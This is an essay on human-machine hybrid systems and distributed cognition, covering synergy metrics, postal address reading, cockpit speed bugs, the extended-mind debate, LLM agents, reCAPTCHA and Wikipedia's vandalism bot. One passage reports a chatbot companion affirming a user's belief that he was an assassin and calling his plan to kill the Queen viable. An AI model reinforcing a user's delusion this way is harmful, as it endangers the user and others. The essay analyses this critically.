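# Human-machine hybrid systems and distributed cognition: when people and software together outperform either alone

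## What is a human-machine hybrid, and what must it beat?

A human-machine hybrid, or hybrid system, consists of people and software that work on one task and produce the result together. Engineers and psychologists have written about such systems since about 1960, under names that include man-computer symbiosis, intelligence amplification and, more recently, human-AI collaboration. Most of this work is motivated by the hope that, because people and machines are good at different things, a sensible combination ought to do better than either alone. Sometimes it does, but whether a hybrid counts as a success depends a good deal on what it is compared with, and people who disagree about the subject often have different comparisons in mind.

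Sorting mail is an ordinary example. At the United States Postal Service (USPS), software tries to read the address on each item from a digital image. When it fails, the image goes to a Remote Encoding Center in Salt Lake City, where an employee works out the destination and types it in. When the center turned 30 in April 2024, it had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

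A step, which engineers also call a function, is any piece of the work that could be given to a person or a machine, such as taking the image or reading the address. In the mail system, people and software share the reading step: software tries first, and people read what it can't. Machines began reading addresses in 1965, according to *Postal Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a white paper from the USPS Office of Inspector General. In the 1990s they could still read fewer than half of the addresses they processed, but by 2024 they could read about 99 percent. Over the same period, the number of encoding centers, where people read the remaining addresses, fell from 55 to one. The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, reports that the workforce at one time was about 32,000 keyers.

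A baseline is the alternative to which the hybrid is compared. For mail, it could be clerks who sort everything by hand or the reading machine alone. The choice matters because in the 1990s the machine alone would have left more than half of the addresses unread, so almost any arrangement that included people would have beaten it.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments on people working with AI, gives useful definitions. H is the performance of the human alone, A that of the machine alone and HA that of the two together, with higher numbers better. The hybrid shows human augmentation if HA > H, and AI augmentation if HA > A. It shows synergy if HA > max(H, A), meaning it beats whichever does better alone. "Augmentation" without an adjective nearly always means the comparison with the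 human. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states the same condition in terms of errors, requiring the team's loss to be smaller than either individual loss.

Suppose a person labels 70 percent of a batch of photographs correctly, a program labels 85 percent correctly, and the person labels 80 percent correctly after seeing the program's suggestions. The hybrid augments the human by 10 percentage points, but there is no synergy because it scores 5 points lower than the program alone. A manager who compared only people with and without the program would see an improvement and might never find out that the program did better by itself.

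This pattern appears in real data. Cabrera, Perer and Hong used the same experimental design for several tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues report two of the results. Participants saw a case together with the AI's prediction and, in some conditions, a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The outcome for fake hotel reviews resembled the invented example, but for bird photographs the hybrid outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone.

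| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Gain over human | Gain over machine | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 85% | 80% | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

The gain over the human alone is larger for the hotel reviews, so ranking the two systems by augmentation would favor the one that lacks synergy.

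A single number can carry the comparison with the better party. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines an index that divides the hybrid's gain by the score of the better party:

index = (HA − max(H, A)) / max(H, A)

The index is −5/85, or about −6 percent, for the invented example and 9/81, or about +11 percent, for the birds. The paper also warns that the index can be positive even when people depend heavily on the machine and become less able to work unaided. Augmentation has a related weakness, because H can change. If months of relying on the program cut the person's solo score from 70 to 60 percent while the hybrid stays at 80, augmentation doubles from 10 points to 20 even though nothing has improved.

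A comparison with "the human alone" also depends on who the human is. Some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tested doctors, others students, and others crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Their human baseline is the average participant in each experiment. A program that augments the average crowdworker may not help a specialist, and synergy with crowdworkers is weak evidence of synergy with specialists.

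Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the practical question is whether the hybrid beats the human alone (augmentation). Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, but they think most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems tacitly assume that the hybrid beats both the human and the machine (synergy), since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. That seems right to me, because if both are available on their own and only accuracy counts, there is no reason to use a hybrid without synergy.

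### When accuracy is the wrong yardstick

Accuracy is rarely all that counts, though. Even if the postal hybrid got the same share of mail to the right door as clerks sorting by hand, it could still save a lot of time or money. In KSL's *Poor penmanship not a problem for U.S. Postal Service*, a keyer explains that without the encoding center, workers would have to sort the unread mail by hand, which takes longer and costs more.

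Coverage, the share of cases for which a party produces any answer, also matters. A reading machine that is almost never wrong about the addresses it can read, and stops on the rest, looks excellent if one scores only its answers. The keyers mostly add coverage. The software fails to read only a tiny percentage of the mail, but that amounts to millions of images a day.

Some errors are also worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as settings where a rare mistake can have extremely serious consequences. Even if an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, it could make sense to keep people in the process if they catch some of these mistakes. That hybrid would fail a comparison based on average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scores that weight each kind of error by its expected consequences, and they ask researchers to report completion time and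 money as well.

Ferrario and colleagues extend the criticism to synergy itself. It is a relative standard, so an unskilled person and a bad program can meet it by performing slightly less badly together. It is also usually treated as a yes-or-no property, which groups negligible gains with large ones and ignores any added training, monitoring or delay. And one can establish it only afterwards, because measuring it requires the right answers, and anyone who already had those would not need a prediction. Ferrario and colleagues would keep the concept, but treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable and look for "efficient" synergy, where the improvement justifies the effort. Giving synergy this smaller role is sensible, though it leaves open how much each of the other considerations should weigh.

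Some tasks are ones that neither a person nor a program can do alone. H and A are then both zero, so any success by the hybrid satisfies HA > max(H, A), and the index above is undefined because it divides by zero. "Better than either" means only that the job got done. That may be a great deal, but it is more informative to compare the hybrid with other ways of doing the job, such as a different hybrid or the same one with fewer people. Vaccaro and colleagues left such tasks out because they required a score for each party alone, so their averages cover only work that the human and the machine could each at least attempt.

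### Licklider and Engelbart

The early advocates of hybrids cared a lot about work that neither people nor the computers of the day could do. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology. The fig tree depends on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together as closely. Existing machines could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated, and he wanted computers to help people formulate them. He also wanted computers to respond fast enough to keep up with events. He described a commander who has a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a twenty-foot printout that took the machine 47 seconds to compute, after the battle is over.

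Licklider's evidence for the need was a study of one person, himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, it explains his division of labor, which gives the machine more or less exactly the work that had eaten his days:

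- People set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They also handle very improbable situations and fill in where the computer has no routine that applies.
- Computers turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They may evaluate simple courses of action statistically. In diagnosis and pattern-matching they do what they profitably can, in a clearly secondary role.

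He excluded two kinds of system from symbiosis: tools that merely extend a human arm or eye, and "semi-automatic" systems, in which people do the work that designers tried and failed to automate. The postal encoding center looks clearly semi-automatic, but it is still a hybrid, and many working hybrids are semi-automatic too.

In his summary, Licklider predicted that the partnership would outperform "man alone", which would now be called augmentation. Elsewhere he hoped for thinking that no human brain had managed and data processing that no existing machine approached, which is closer to synergy, but he did not measure either kind of gain.

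Licklider also expected the arrangement to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but argued for a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group looking at Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, which makes his forecast hard to refute. The arrangement for sorting mail was also expected to be temporary. When the Salt Lake City center opened in 1994, it was expected to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's 2016 article *The first and last of its kind*. Keyers across the country processed 19 billion images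 in 1997. Their share of the work then shrank much as people had predicted, but the center was still open twenty years after its expected end.

Two years after Licklider's paper, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a research program at the Stanford Research Institute in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer this way. He defined augmentation as faster and better understanding, faster and better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble, so his definition covered much more than accuracy. He pictured an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, moves walls and decides what to check. The computer draws the hillside from any angle, looks up catalog data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and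 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Up to this point the split resembles Licklider's, but Engelbart analyzed the steps more finely. He distinguished processes that happen entirely within a person, processes that an artifact executes without human intervention, and composite processes that contain both. He also treated the "executive" capability that calls up these steps in the right order as a process in its own right. If a memo is a paragraph long, the writer can plan and compose it mentally, and only producing and distributing the copy involve tools. If it is long and difficult, every stage becomes composite, because the writer plans on paper and revises drafts. The same task can therefore divide differently on different occasions, which makes any fixed list of human steps and machine steps seem rather approximate.

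He also questioned the idea of a human alone. A person who works effectively in a modern society already relies on language, artifacts, methods and training, so the "unaided" baseline is already augmented. To show how much even a pencil contributes, his group tied one to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and hurrying made it larger. This was a crude demonstration, not a controlled comparison, but his point about baselines holds. The value of H will differ depending on whether the person has a pencil, a search engine or neither.

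Engelbart thought "synergism" was the most likely source of intelligence, and he used the dictionary definition of a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. In the later experimental literature, synergy only requires beating the better party. The older condition would usually be impossible to meet with accuracy scores, since 70 percent and 85 percent already add up to more than any system can score. Engelbart used the word to claim that simple processes, suitably arranged, yield abilities that none of them has separately. He therefore credited the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, language, tools, methods and training. That is close to what researchers now call distributed cognition, the view that a system of people, tools and records can carry out thinking that isn't contained in any one person's head.

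## How can people and instruments form one thinking system?

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins traced a particular piece of information through the kind of system Engelbart described, which Engelbart had not done. Hutchins's example was one small job that airline crews do on practically every flight.

Psychologists who study thinking usually ask how one person represents information, and how those representations change and combine. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, asks the same questions about a group of people together with their tools. His unit of study is the cockpit, including both pilots. On this view, thinking means creating representations, passing them between people and objects, and transforming them along the way. A representation is anything that holds information for the system, such as a number in a pilot's head, a spoken word, a printed card or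 the position of a marker on a dial. In one respect the cockpit is easier to study than a single person, because an observer can see or hear some of its representations directly.

His example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He took the procedure from a major airline's operations manual and interpreted it using what he had seen as an observer on more than 100 flights. He admits that his account is somewhat stylized, because real cockpit talk would overwhelm readers who aren't pilots.

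### Preparing to land

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to change the wings' shape by extending slats (normally on the front edge) and flaps (normally on the back edge). Each setting has a minimum maneuvering speed, which leaves a reasonable margin above the speed at which the wing stalls, or stops producing enough lift. The crew can't extend everything early because the air puts heavy loads on flaps and slats at high speed, so they have to match the setting fairly closely to the speed during the descent. They also need a landing speed high enough for control in the air and low enough to stop on the runway. All these speeds depend on the airplane's weight, so the crew can't rely on one memorized set of numbers.

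One pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the airplane. The "pilot not flying" talks to air traffic control, operates the systems and reads the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot not flying looks up the speeds.

A display on the cockpit's center panel continuously computes the airplane's weight, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's illustration. The pilot not flying takes a booklet with one card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds, turns to the 122,000-pound card and posts it where both pilots can see it. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so the pilots get the right speeds by picking the right card, without doing any arithmetic.

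| Wing setting on the 122,000 lb card | Speed in knots | Marker on the dial? |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps 11° | 155 | No |
| Flaps 15° | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps 28° | 142 | No |
| Flaps 40° | 137 | No |
| Landing speed, flaps 28° | 132 | No |
| Landing speed, flaps 40° | 128 | Yes |

The pilot not flying then reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them so the other can check that they were heard correctly. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four sliding markers on its edge, called speed bugs. Both pilots set their markers to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

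The markers divide the dial into regions, and the needle moves through them as the airplane slows. The airplane needs its slats out between 227 and 177, flaps at 11 or 15 degrees between 177 and 152, and flaps at 28 or 40 degrees between 152 and 128. Speeds below 128 are dangerous. When the needle gets near the first marker, the pilot flying calls for the setting that extends the slats. The pilot not flying can check that the speed suits the call, and then moves a handle to the matching label. Some airlines also require both pilots to confirm on an indicator light that the slats are out before the airplane slows past that marker. The calls for flaps work the same way.

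As part of the final approach checklist, each pilot compares the markers on one dial with those on the other and with the card, and says that they are set and cross-checked. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means 500 feet above the airfield, 4 knots too fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. The pilot flying hears the speed and can keep looking at other things.

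A fifth marker, an orange one inside the instrument, shows the target speed. The pilot not flying has to speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off, and can check this without subtracting. The base of the orange marker is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is close enough. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the Boeing 757/767 airspeed indicator told Hutchins that they don't give the width of the base. Engineers draw it that wide so that pilots can find it easily without its ever hiding more than one large tick mark.

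### What the markers change

Hutchins describes a cockpit's speed markers as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds", and he thinks the common description of them as a memory aid is a mistake. Without markers, a pilot would have to remember the number 177 and what it is for, read the needle's value off the scale, and compare the two numbers. With markers, the pilot has to know what each marker means and see whether the needle is close to one of them. The pilot's memory for numbers is no better than before, but the job is easier and hardly requires numbers. Hutchins calls the process memory because the crew creates a representation, keeps it, and later uses it to organize what it does.

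The distinction is more than a choice of words because it changes what a researcher would study. If the markers helped pilots remember, the obvious study would test how well pilots recall the speeds. Hutchins says he doesn't know how long or how well pilots remember them, and on his account they could recall them badly and still fly a good approach. It would be more useful to examine the card, the read-back and the dials.

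The properties of the system depend a good deal on the objects in it. A spoken number is gone at once, and an interruption can make someone forget a number, but a marker stays where the pilot put it. The crew can therefore do the work in a quiet period and use the result ten to fifteen minutes later, when they are busy. The pilot flying calls for flaps and the other pilot moves the handle, probably so that the pilot flying can keep both hands on the controls. As a side effect, a second person can check the speed before the flaps move.

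Hutchins emphasizes how redundant all this is, since the same speeds end up on the card, on two dials and, to some extent, in two memories. But not all of this redundancy protects against the same errors. If the pilot not flying turns to the wrong card, the announcement, the read-back and both sets of markers will all have the same wrong speeds. Comparing the weight on the card with the weight display, which sits a few inches above the card's usual place, would expose the error. Hutchins notes that this check is very easy and that the slat confirmation may prompt it, but the procedure does not force anyone to make it.

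Hutchins never observed a crew failing to compute and set the approach speeds. However, he did not compare crews with and without markers, so his study explains how the arrangement works but does not measure how much safer it is.

### Navigation teams and design principles

Hutchins had been studying ships for longer than cockpits. In 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a Navy research center in San Diego, he began the project that became *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). On the open sea, one sailor usually does all the navigation. Near a port, the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Some members view landmarks through a telescopic sight and report each direction, or bearing, as three digits. Another member, the plotter, turns the digits back into directions and draws them as lines on a chart. Two lines are enough to fix the ship's position, but the team always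 uses three, which in practice cross in a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows, so the plotter can see the error during ordinary work.

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed and recorded such teams aboard several ships. The teams made surprisingly many errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them internally, so the errors would not have been apparent from the output alone. The triangle partly explains this. Sailors also start by gathering bearings and move up to processing them, so whoever is in a position to notice a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it and can often guess what went wrong. Hutchins argues from cases like this that a team with its instruments has different cognitive properties from its members. These teams are a fairly convincing example, since they were reliable even though their members often made mistakes.

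In the same observations, sailors who took bearings often treated them as digits read off a scale and didn't picture the direction, so they passed on errors they could have noticed. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the whole 360-degree circle while they work. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and stays out of the calculations. If the evaluator helped with the calculations, there might be fewer errors, but fewer people would be free to notice the remaining ones.

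Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, turned these studies into a program for designing computer systems. They define a cognitive process by which elements work together in it, so it can take place between several people, and happening in a brain is not enough to make a process cognitive. They also count handling objects and exchanging representations as mechanisms of thinking, alongside manipulating symbols in the head. They then look for thinking that is spread across a group, between people and material things, or over time, as when the markers that a crew sets early change what it has to do later. They expect that people will generally off-load mental effort onto their surroundings when that is practical, and that keeping the parts of a system coordinated will take effort too. Anyone who adds software to a team should probably consider both, since the software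 may save effort on the task but use some of it up again on coordination.

Hollan and colleagues' best example of the theory's practical use is the airspeed tape, the digital display that replaced the round dial in advanced cockpits. The tape showed the speed, which was the instrument's official purpose, but pilots had rarely thought of the speed as a number. They had used the layout of the dial, and the tape's designers did not notice this when they removed the features pilots used. The Boeing 737-700, the newest cockpit at the time, went back to a digital copy of the old dial. The researchers think this was probably better than the tapes, though they would have preferred designers who understood how pilots used the dial. They do not report how much worse pilots performed with the tapes.

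### Is a notebook part of the mind?

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers make a claim much like Hutchins's in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that some of a person's thinking, and even some of their beliefs, can lie outside the body. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

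Their other case concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. It is a constant in his life, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. They add that he consciously accepted the entry when he wrote it, but they aren't sure that a belief requires this. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

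Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, distinguishes his theory of distributed cognition from Clark and Chalmers's extended mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out one kind of cognition, since in their view the mind only sometimes extends beyond the brain. Hutchins treats distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, including the interaction of very large numbers of neurons inside one brain. The extended mind also has a center, the person whose mind is extending. *Enculturating the Supersized Mind* similarly criticizes Clark for leaving the brain in control of assembling the larger system. Hutchins assumes no center and investigates case by case whether a system has one. People waiting in line at a counter are a simple example of a system without one. The line records the order in which they arrived, so nobody has to remember it.

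The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the extended mind. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Coupled things interact causally, but that does not make one part of the other. The neurons that control a muscle, for instance, are not part of the muscle. A rock that someone always carries and trusts completely would not become part of that person's memory either.

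The joke is a weaker objection than it looks. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, but neurons are still parts of something that does. Clark and Chalmers also don't rely on coupling alone, because the notebook has to hold information that guides Otto's actions the way memory guides Inga's. In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark argues that the objections don't undermine the argument for the extended mind.

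Adams and Aizawa do more than object, however. They propose two conditions that mark off the cognitive from everything else:

- **Content.** A cognitive process must involve some representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Clark's counterexample is a person who reasons by picturing overlapping circles, where the overlap has a conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention gives meaning to circles on paper, and that it doesn't follow that a mental picture gets its meaning in the same way.
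- **Causal process.** Cognition must work by certain kinds of causal process, and the evidence so far locates those in the brain. Clark suggests that one account of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both Otto's notebook and ordinary memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that this is only a possibility, and that brains process information on different principles from gadgets such as DVD players, personal computers and cell phones.

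The condition on content seems too weak to settle the matter. It requires only that some part of the process have meaning of its own, and Otto's brain would supply that even if the notebook counted as part of the process. The argument therefore depends mainly on the condition on causal processes, whose supporting examples are out of date. Adams and Aizawa wrote that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions while the gadgets they discussed cannot, and computers now do both. They could still say that computers do it differently, but they concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so it is hard to say which differences should count.

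People who build or evaluate hybrid systems don't need to settle this dispute. If Adams and Aizawa are right, it may be imprecise to say that a cockpit "remembers". But the speeds would still pass from the weight display to the card, the pilots' speech, the dials and the flap handle, and choosing the wrong card would still carry the error into every later step.

### Description without prediction

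Hutchins says that no set of experiments could prove or disprove the distributed cognition perspective, because it makes no empirical claims of its own. Researchers who adopt it can pose hypotheses that evidence could refute, and he treats the extended mind as one of them. But the perspective applies equally to well and badly designed cockpits, so it does not alone imply that a hybrid will work well.

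Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition does not predict when people and software together will outperform either alone. Predicting this requires knowing how often each party is wrong, whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases, and whether anyone can tell who is right. Hutchins's account of the MD-80 cockpit gives no figures for any of these. It also doesn't establish whether software could take over the second pilot's job, or what happens to a crew's attention and skill when automation does more of the flying. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a memory system for people working with AI, draws heavily on Hutchins but criticizes his theory for describing how memory and reasoning work in context without specifying what to build.

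### Language models and agents

Several recent writers have nevertheless applied these ideas to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own, and to agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Zhou, Chai and colleagues make the most detailed case in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), where they argue that much of the recent gain in agents' reliability has come from changes around the model rather than in it. Developers give the model a memory store, written instructions for recurring jobs, and fixed formats for communicating with tools. Without these, an agent adding a feature to a large program would need to hold the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. They point out that a shopping list doesn't enlarge anybody's memory, but lets people recognize items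 instead of recalling them, which is easier. The speed markers help pilots in much the same way.

Zhou and colleagues adopt the engineering lesson but not the stronger claims about where a mind ends. Their account is closer to Clark and Chalmers's than to Hutchins's in that it has a center. The model takes Otto's place, and they judge everything around it largely by what it does for the model. People appear at particular points, for example to approve an action. This may describe many agents accurately, but it makes the people who share the task easier to overlook.

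The choice of unit also affects what researchers can say about a model's abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may lack an ability on its own but gain it when developers add software around it or place it among other agents. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether "the AI" can do something and both be right. The same ambiguity affects baselines, since "the machine alone" can mean the model or the model with its tools.

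In *Channels and Substrates* (2026), Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher use distributed cognition to analyze data work spread over phones, headsets and wall displays. They treat both a glance at a colleague and a gesture on a tablet as information passing from one medium to another, and they ask how much each route can carry, how precisely, and whether it suits the setting. For example, a factory technician whose hands are full of tools can't use gestures. *Natural Language Programming* (2026) interprets prompts and conversation histories as working memory that a person and a language model share outside the person's head.

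Unlike a speed card, which stays the same whatever the crew does, a language model composes new material in response to what the user says. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), an AI system takes part in cognition when its output affects the representations from which people form a decision, as when it selects the evidence, summarizes a disagreement or proposes the alternatives. This criterion requires no claim about whether the machine understands or experiences anything, and it shows how much influence a system can have on a decision that a person formally makes.

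Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes what can go wrong. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow after spending weeks telling a chatbot companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot had affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin and assured him that the plan was viable. Osler argues that such a delusion can be distributed, meaning that the person and the chatbot sustain it together. Chail had a clinical diagnosis, and a single case can't show how often this happens or what he would have done without the chatbot. Still, it exposes a difficulty for the theory. Osler, following earlier writers, treats integration as a matter of degree that rises with trust, easy access and personalization, much the same qualities that made Otto's notebook look like part of his mind. A chatbot can have all of them and still be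 wrong. Osler adds that a chatbot acts both as a tool and as something like another person, so its agreement can feel like independent confirmation. When a pilot reads back a speed, the other pilot can compare it with the card, but the agreement Chail got from his chatbot had no comparable check behind it.

Members of the navigation teams also knew one another's jobs, an advantage that teams of people and AI often lack. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that knowledge in long projects is likely to be spread over people, agents, code repositories and other documents, and that learning within such teams is often one-sided. People can learn how an AI system behaves and where it makes mistakes, while the system maintains no model of the people. A plotter who receives an odd bearing can work out what the sailor at the sight probably did, because the plotter once did that job.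 An agent with no model of its human colleague would have to treat an odd instruction like any other, unless someone had written down enough about the person and the work for it to notice the problem.

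## Can people and software do each other's jobs inside a system?

In the cockpit that Hutchins studied, a short program could probably look up the speeds, taking the airplane's weight and returning four speeds. The Postal Service already uses both software and people to read addresses. The sorting machinery works the same way whether the software or a keyer in Salt Lake City supplies an item's destination.

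These examples suggest that if designers define a step by its inputs and required outputs, either a person or a program can do it without changes to the rest of the system. Designing a hybrid would then mostly mean picking the better performer for each step. But the definition has to include everything the rest of the system gets from whoever does the step. The pilot who moves the flap handle can also check the speed, and a definition that mentioned only the handle would leave out that check.

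### Fitts's list

Engineers call the choice of which steps go to people and which to machines function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a list of 11 abilities, each of which they assigned to people or to machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which looks like this in shortened form:

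| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
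| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, so their list is not a rule for automating everything in the right-hand column and leaving the rest to people. Several entries have since moved. Computers now store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember, and machine learning draws general rules from examples, which is a form of inductive reasoning. These changes are consistent with interchangeability, which allows a step to stay the same while the better performer changes, as when address reading moved from keyers to software.

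De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an explanation of which functions engineers have chosen to automate, not as a design recipe. They think it captures the main pattern, that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better. They concede that it leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, cost, learning and much else. It also leaves out tasks that people and machines do equally well. The engineer William Rouse asked why such tasks should belong permanently to either one, and designers have since built systems that shift steps between people and machines as the workload changes.

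A designer can specify a step quite precisely and still need a person to carry it out, because describing a step's output is much easier than describing how to produce it. Very few people, for example, can explain how they recognize a dog in a picture. This is a reply to an older objection that anyone who can describe a step exactly can probably build a machine to do it, so people will end up with only the steps that nobody can describe. Fitts accepted something like this objection in 1962, when he wrote that failure to build such a machine only shows ignorance of how people do the job.

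### Programs that call on people

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn built several systems on this principle, which he called human computation. A program runs the job, hands some steps to people and uses their answers as it would use a subroutine's output. His ESP Game, which went online in 2003, collected labels for pictures when software was still bad at recognizing what they showed. The program paired strangers who couldn't communicate, showed both the same picture and asked each to guess what the other was typing. When both typed the same word, they scored points and the program stored the word as a label. It could then ban that word for later pairs to get new labels. Von Ahn and Laura Dabbish reported that 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 pictures in four months. No individual player had to be trustworthy, because two strangers are unlikely to type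 the same word unless it relates to the picture.

Von Ahn's next system, reCAPTCHA, used a security test that many websites already had. A CAPTCHA asks visitors to type some distorted text to show that they aren't programs. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, von Ahn and colleagues explained how reCAPTCHA used this typing to transcribe old books and newspapers:

1. Two text-recognition programs read the same scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or if the word wasn't in an English dictionary, reCAPTCHA marked it as suspicious.
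2. A visitor to a website saw the suspicious word next to a control word whose spelling reCAPTCHA already knew. Both were distorted, and the visitor had to type both without knowing which was which.
3. If the visitor got the control word right, the answer for the other word counted as one vote. Each program's original reading counted as half a vote.
4. A spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. Two visitors who agreed with each other and with one program were enough, and so were three visitors who agreed among themselves.

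Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles (24,080 words) from the archive of *The New York Times*. It got 99.1 percent of the words right, while standard text recognition got 83.5 percent. Professional transcribers who check one another's work also exceed 99 percent, so the hybrid was much more accurate than software alone but only about as accurate as skilled people. It was cheaper than hiring them because website visitors had to type something anyway.

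The voting rule makes people and programs almost literally interchangeable, since one person's vote counts as much as two programs' votes. Their jobs still differed, because the programs read every word and visitors saw only the difficult ones. The rule also relies on people making their mistakes independently. If three visitors all got their answer from the same place, their agreement is not good evidence about a smudged word. The arrangement also turned out to be temporary. By 2014, Google's own software could read the hardest distorted text in reCAPTCHA with 99.8 percent accuracy.

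### When ClueBot NG went down

Wikipedia is a tougher test, because one of its programs broke down several times while everything around it kept running. Anyone can edit an article, and most edits appear immediately, so readers can see gibberish or hate speech until someone restores the earlier version. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) estimate in *ORES* that volunteers checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours a day to review the 290,000 daily edits to all the language versions. They estimate that a reasonably good program can cut this to 48.3 hours by setting aside the 90 percent of edits that are very unlikely to contain blatant vandalism.

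By the end of the 2000s, software did a good deal of Wikipedia's routine editing. Geiger's *The Social Roles of Bots and Assisted Editing Programs* reports that bots, programs that edit on their own, made 16.33 percent of more than 12 million edits from early 2009. People using semi-automatic tools made about another 12 percent. Earlier researchers had put the bots' share at 3 to 5 percent in 2005 and 2006.

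ClueBot NG is a bot that finds and reverts vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia without human approval. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 55 percent of vandalism if its operators let it wrongly flag 0.25 percent of good edits, and about 40 percent if they allow only 0.1 percent. The operators moved to the stricter setting, which leaves more of the vandalism for volunteers to find.

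In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments and compared how quickly Wikipedia dealt with bad edits with and without the bot. The time to revert an edit almost doubled without it. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but the rest of the system eventually reverted the bad ones. The abstract credits this to "other agents", which could include other bots, though Geiger credits people in a blog post about the study.

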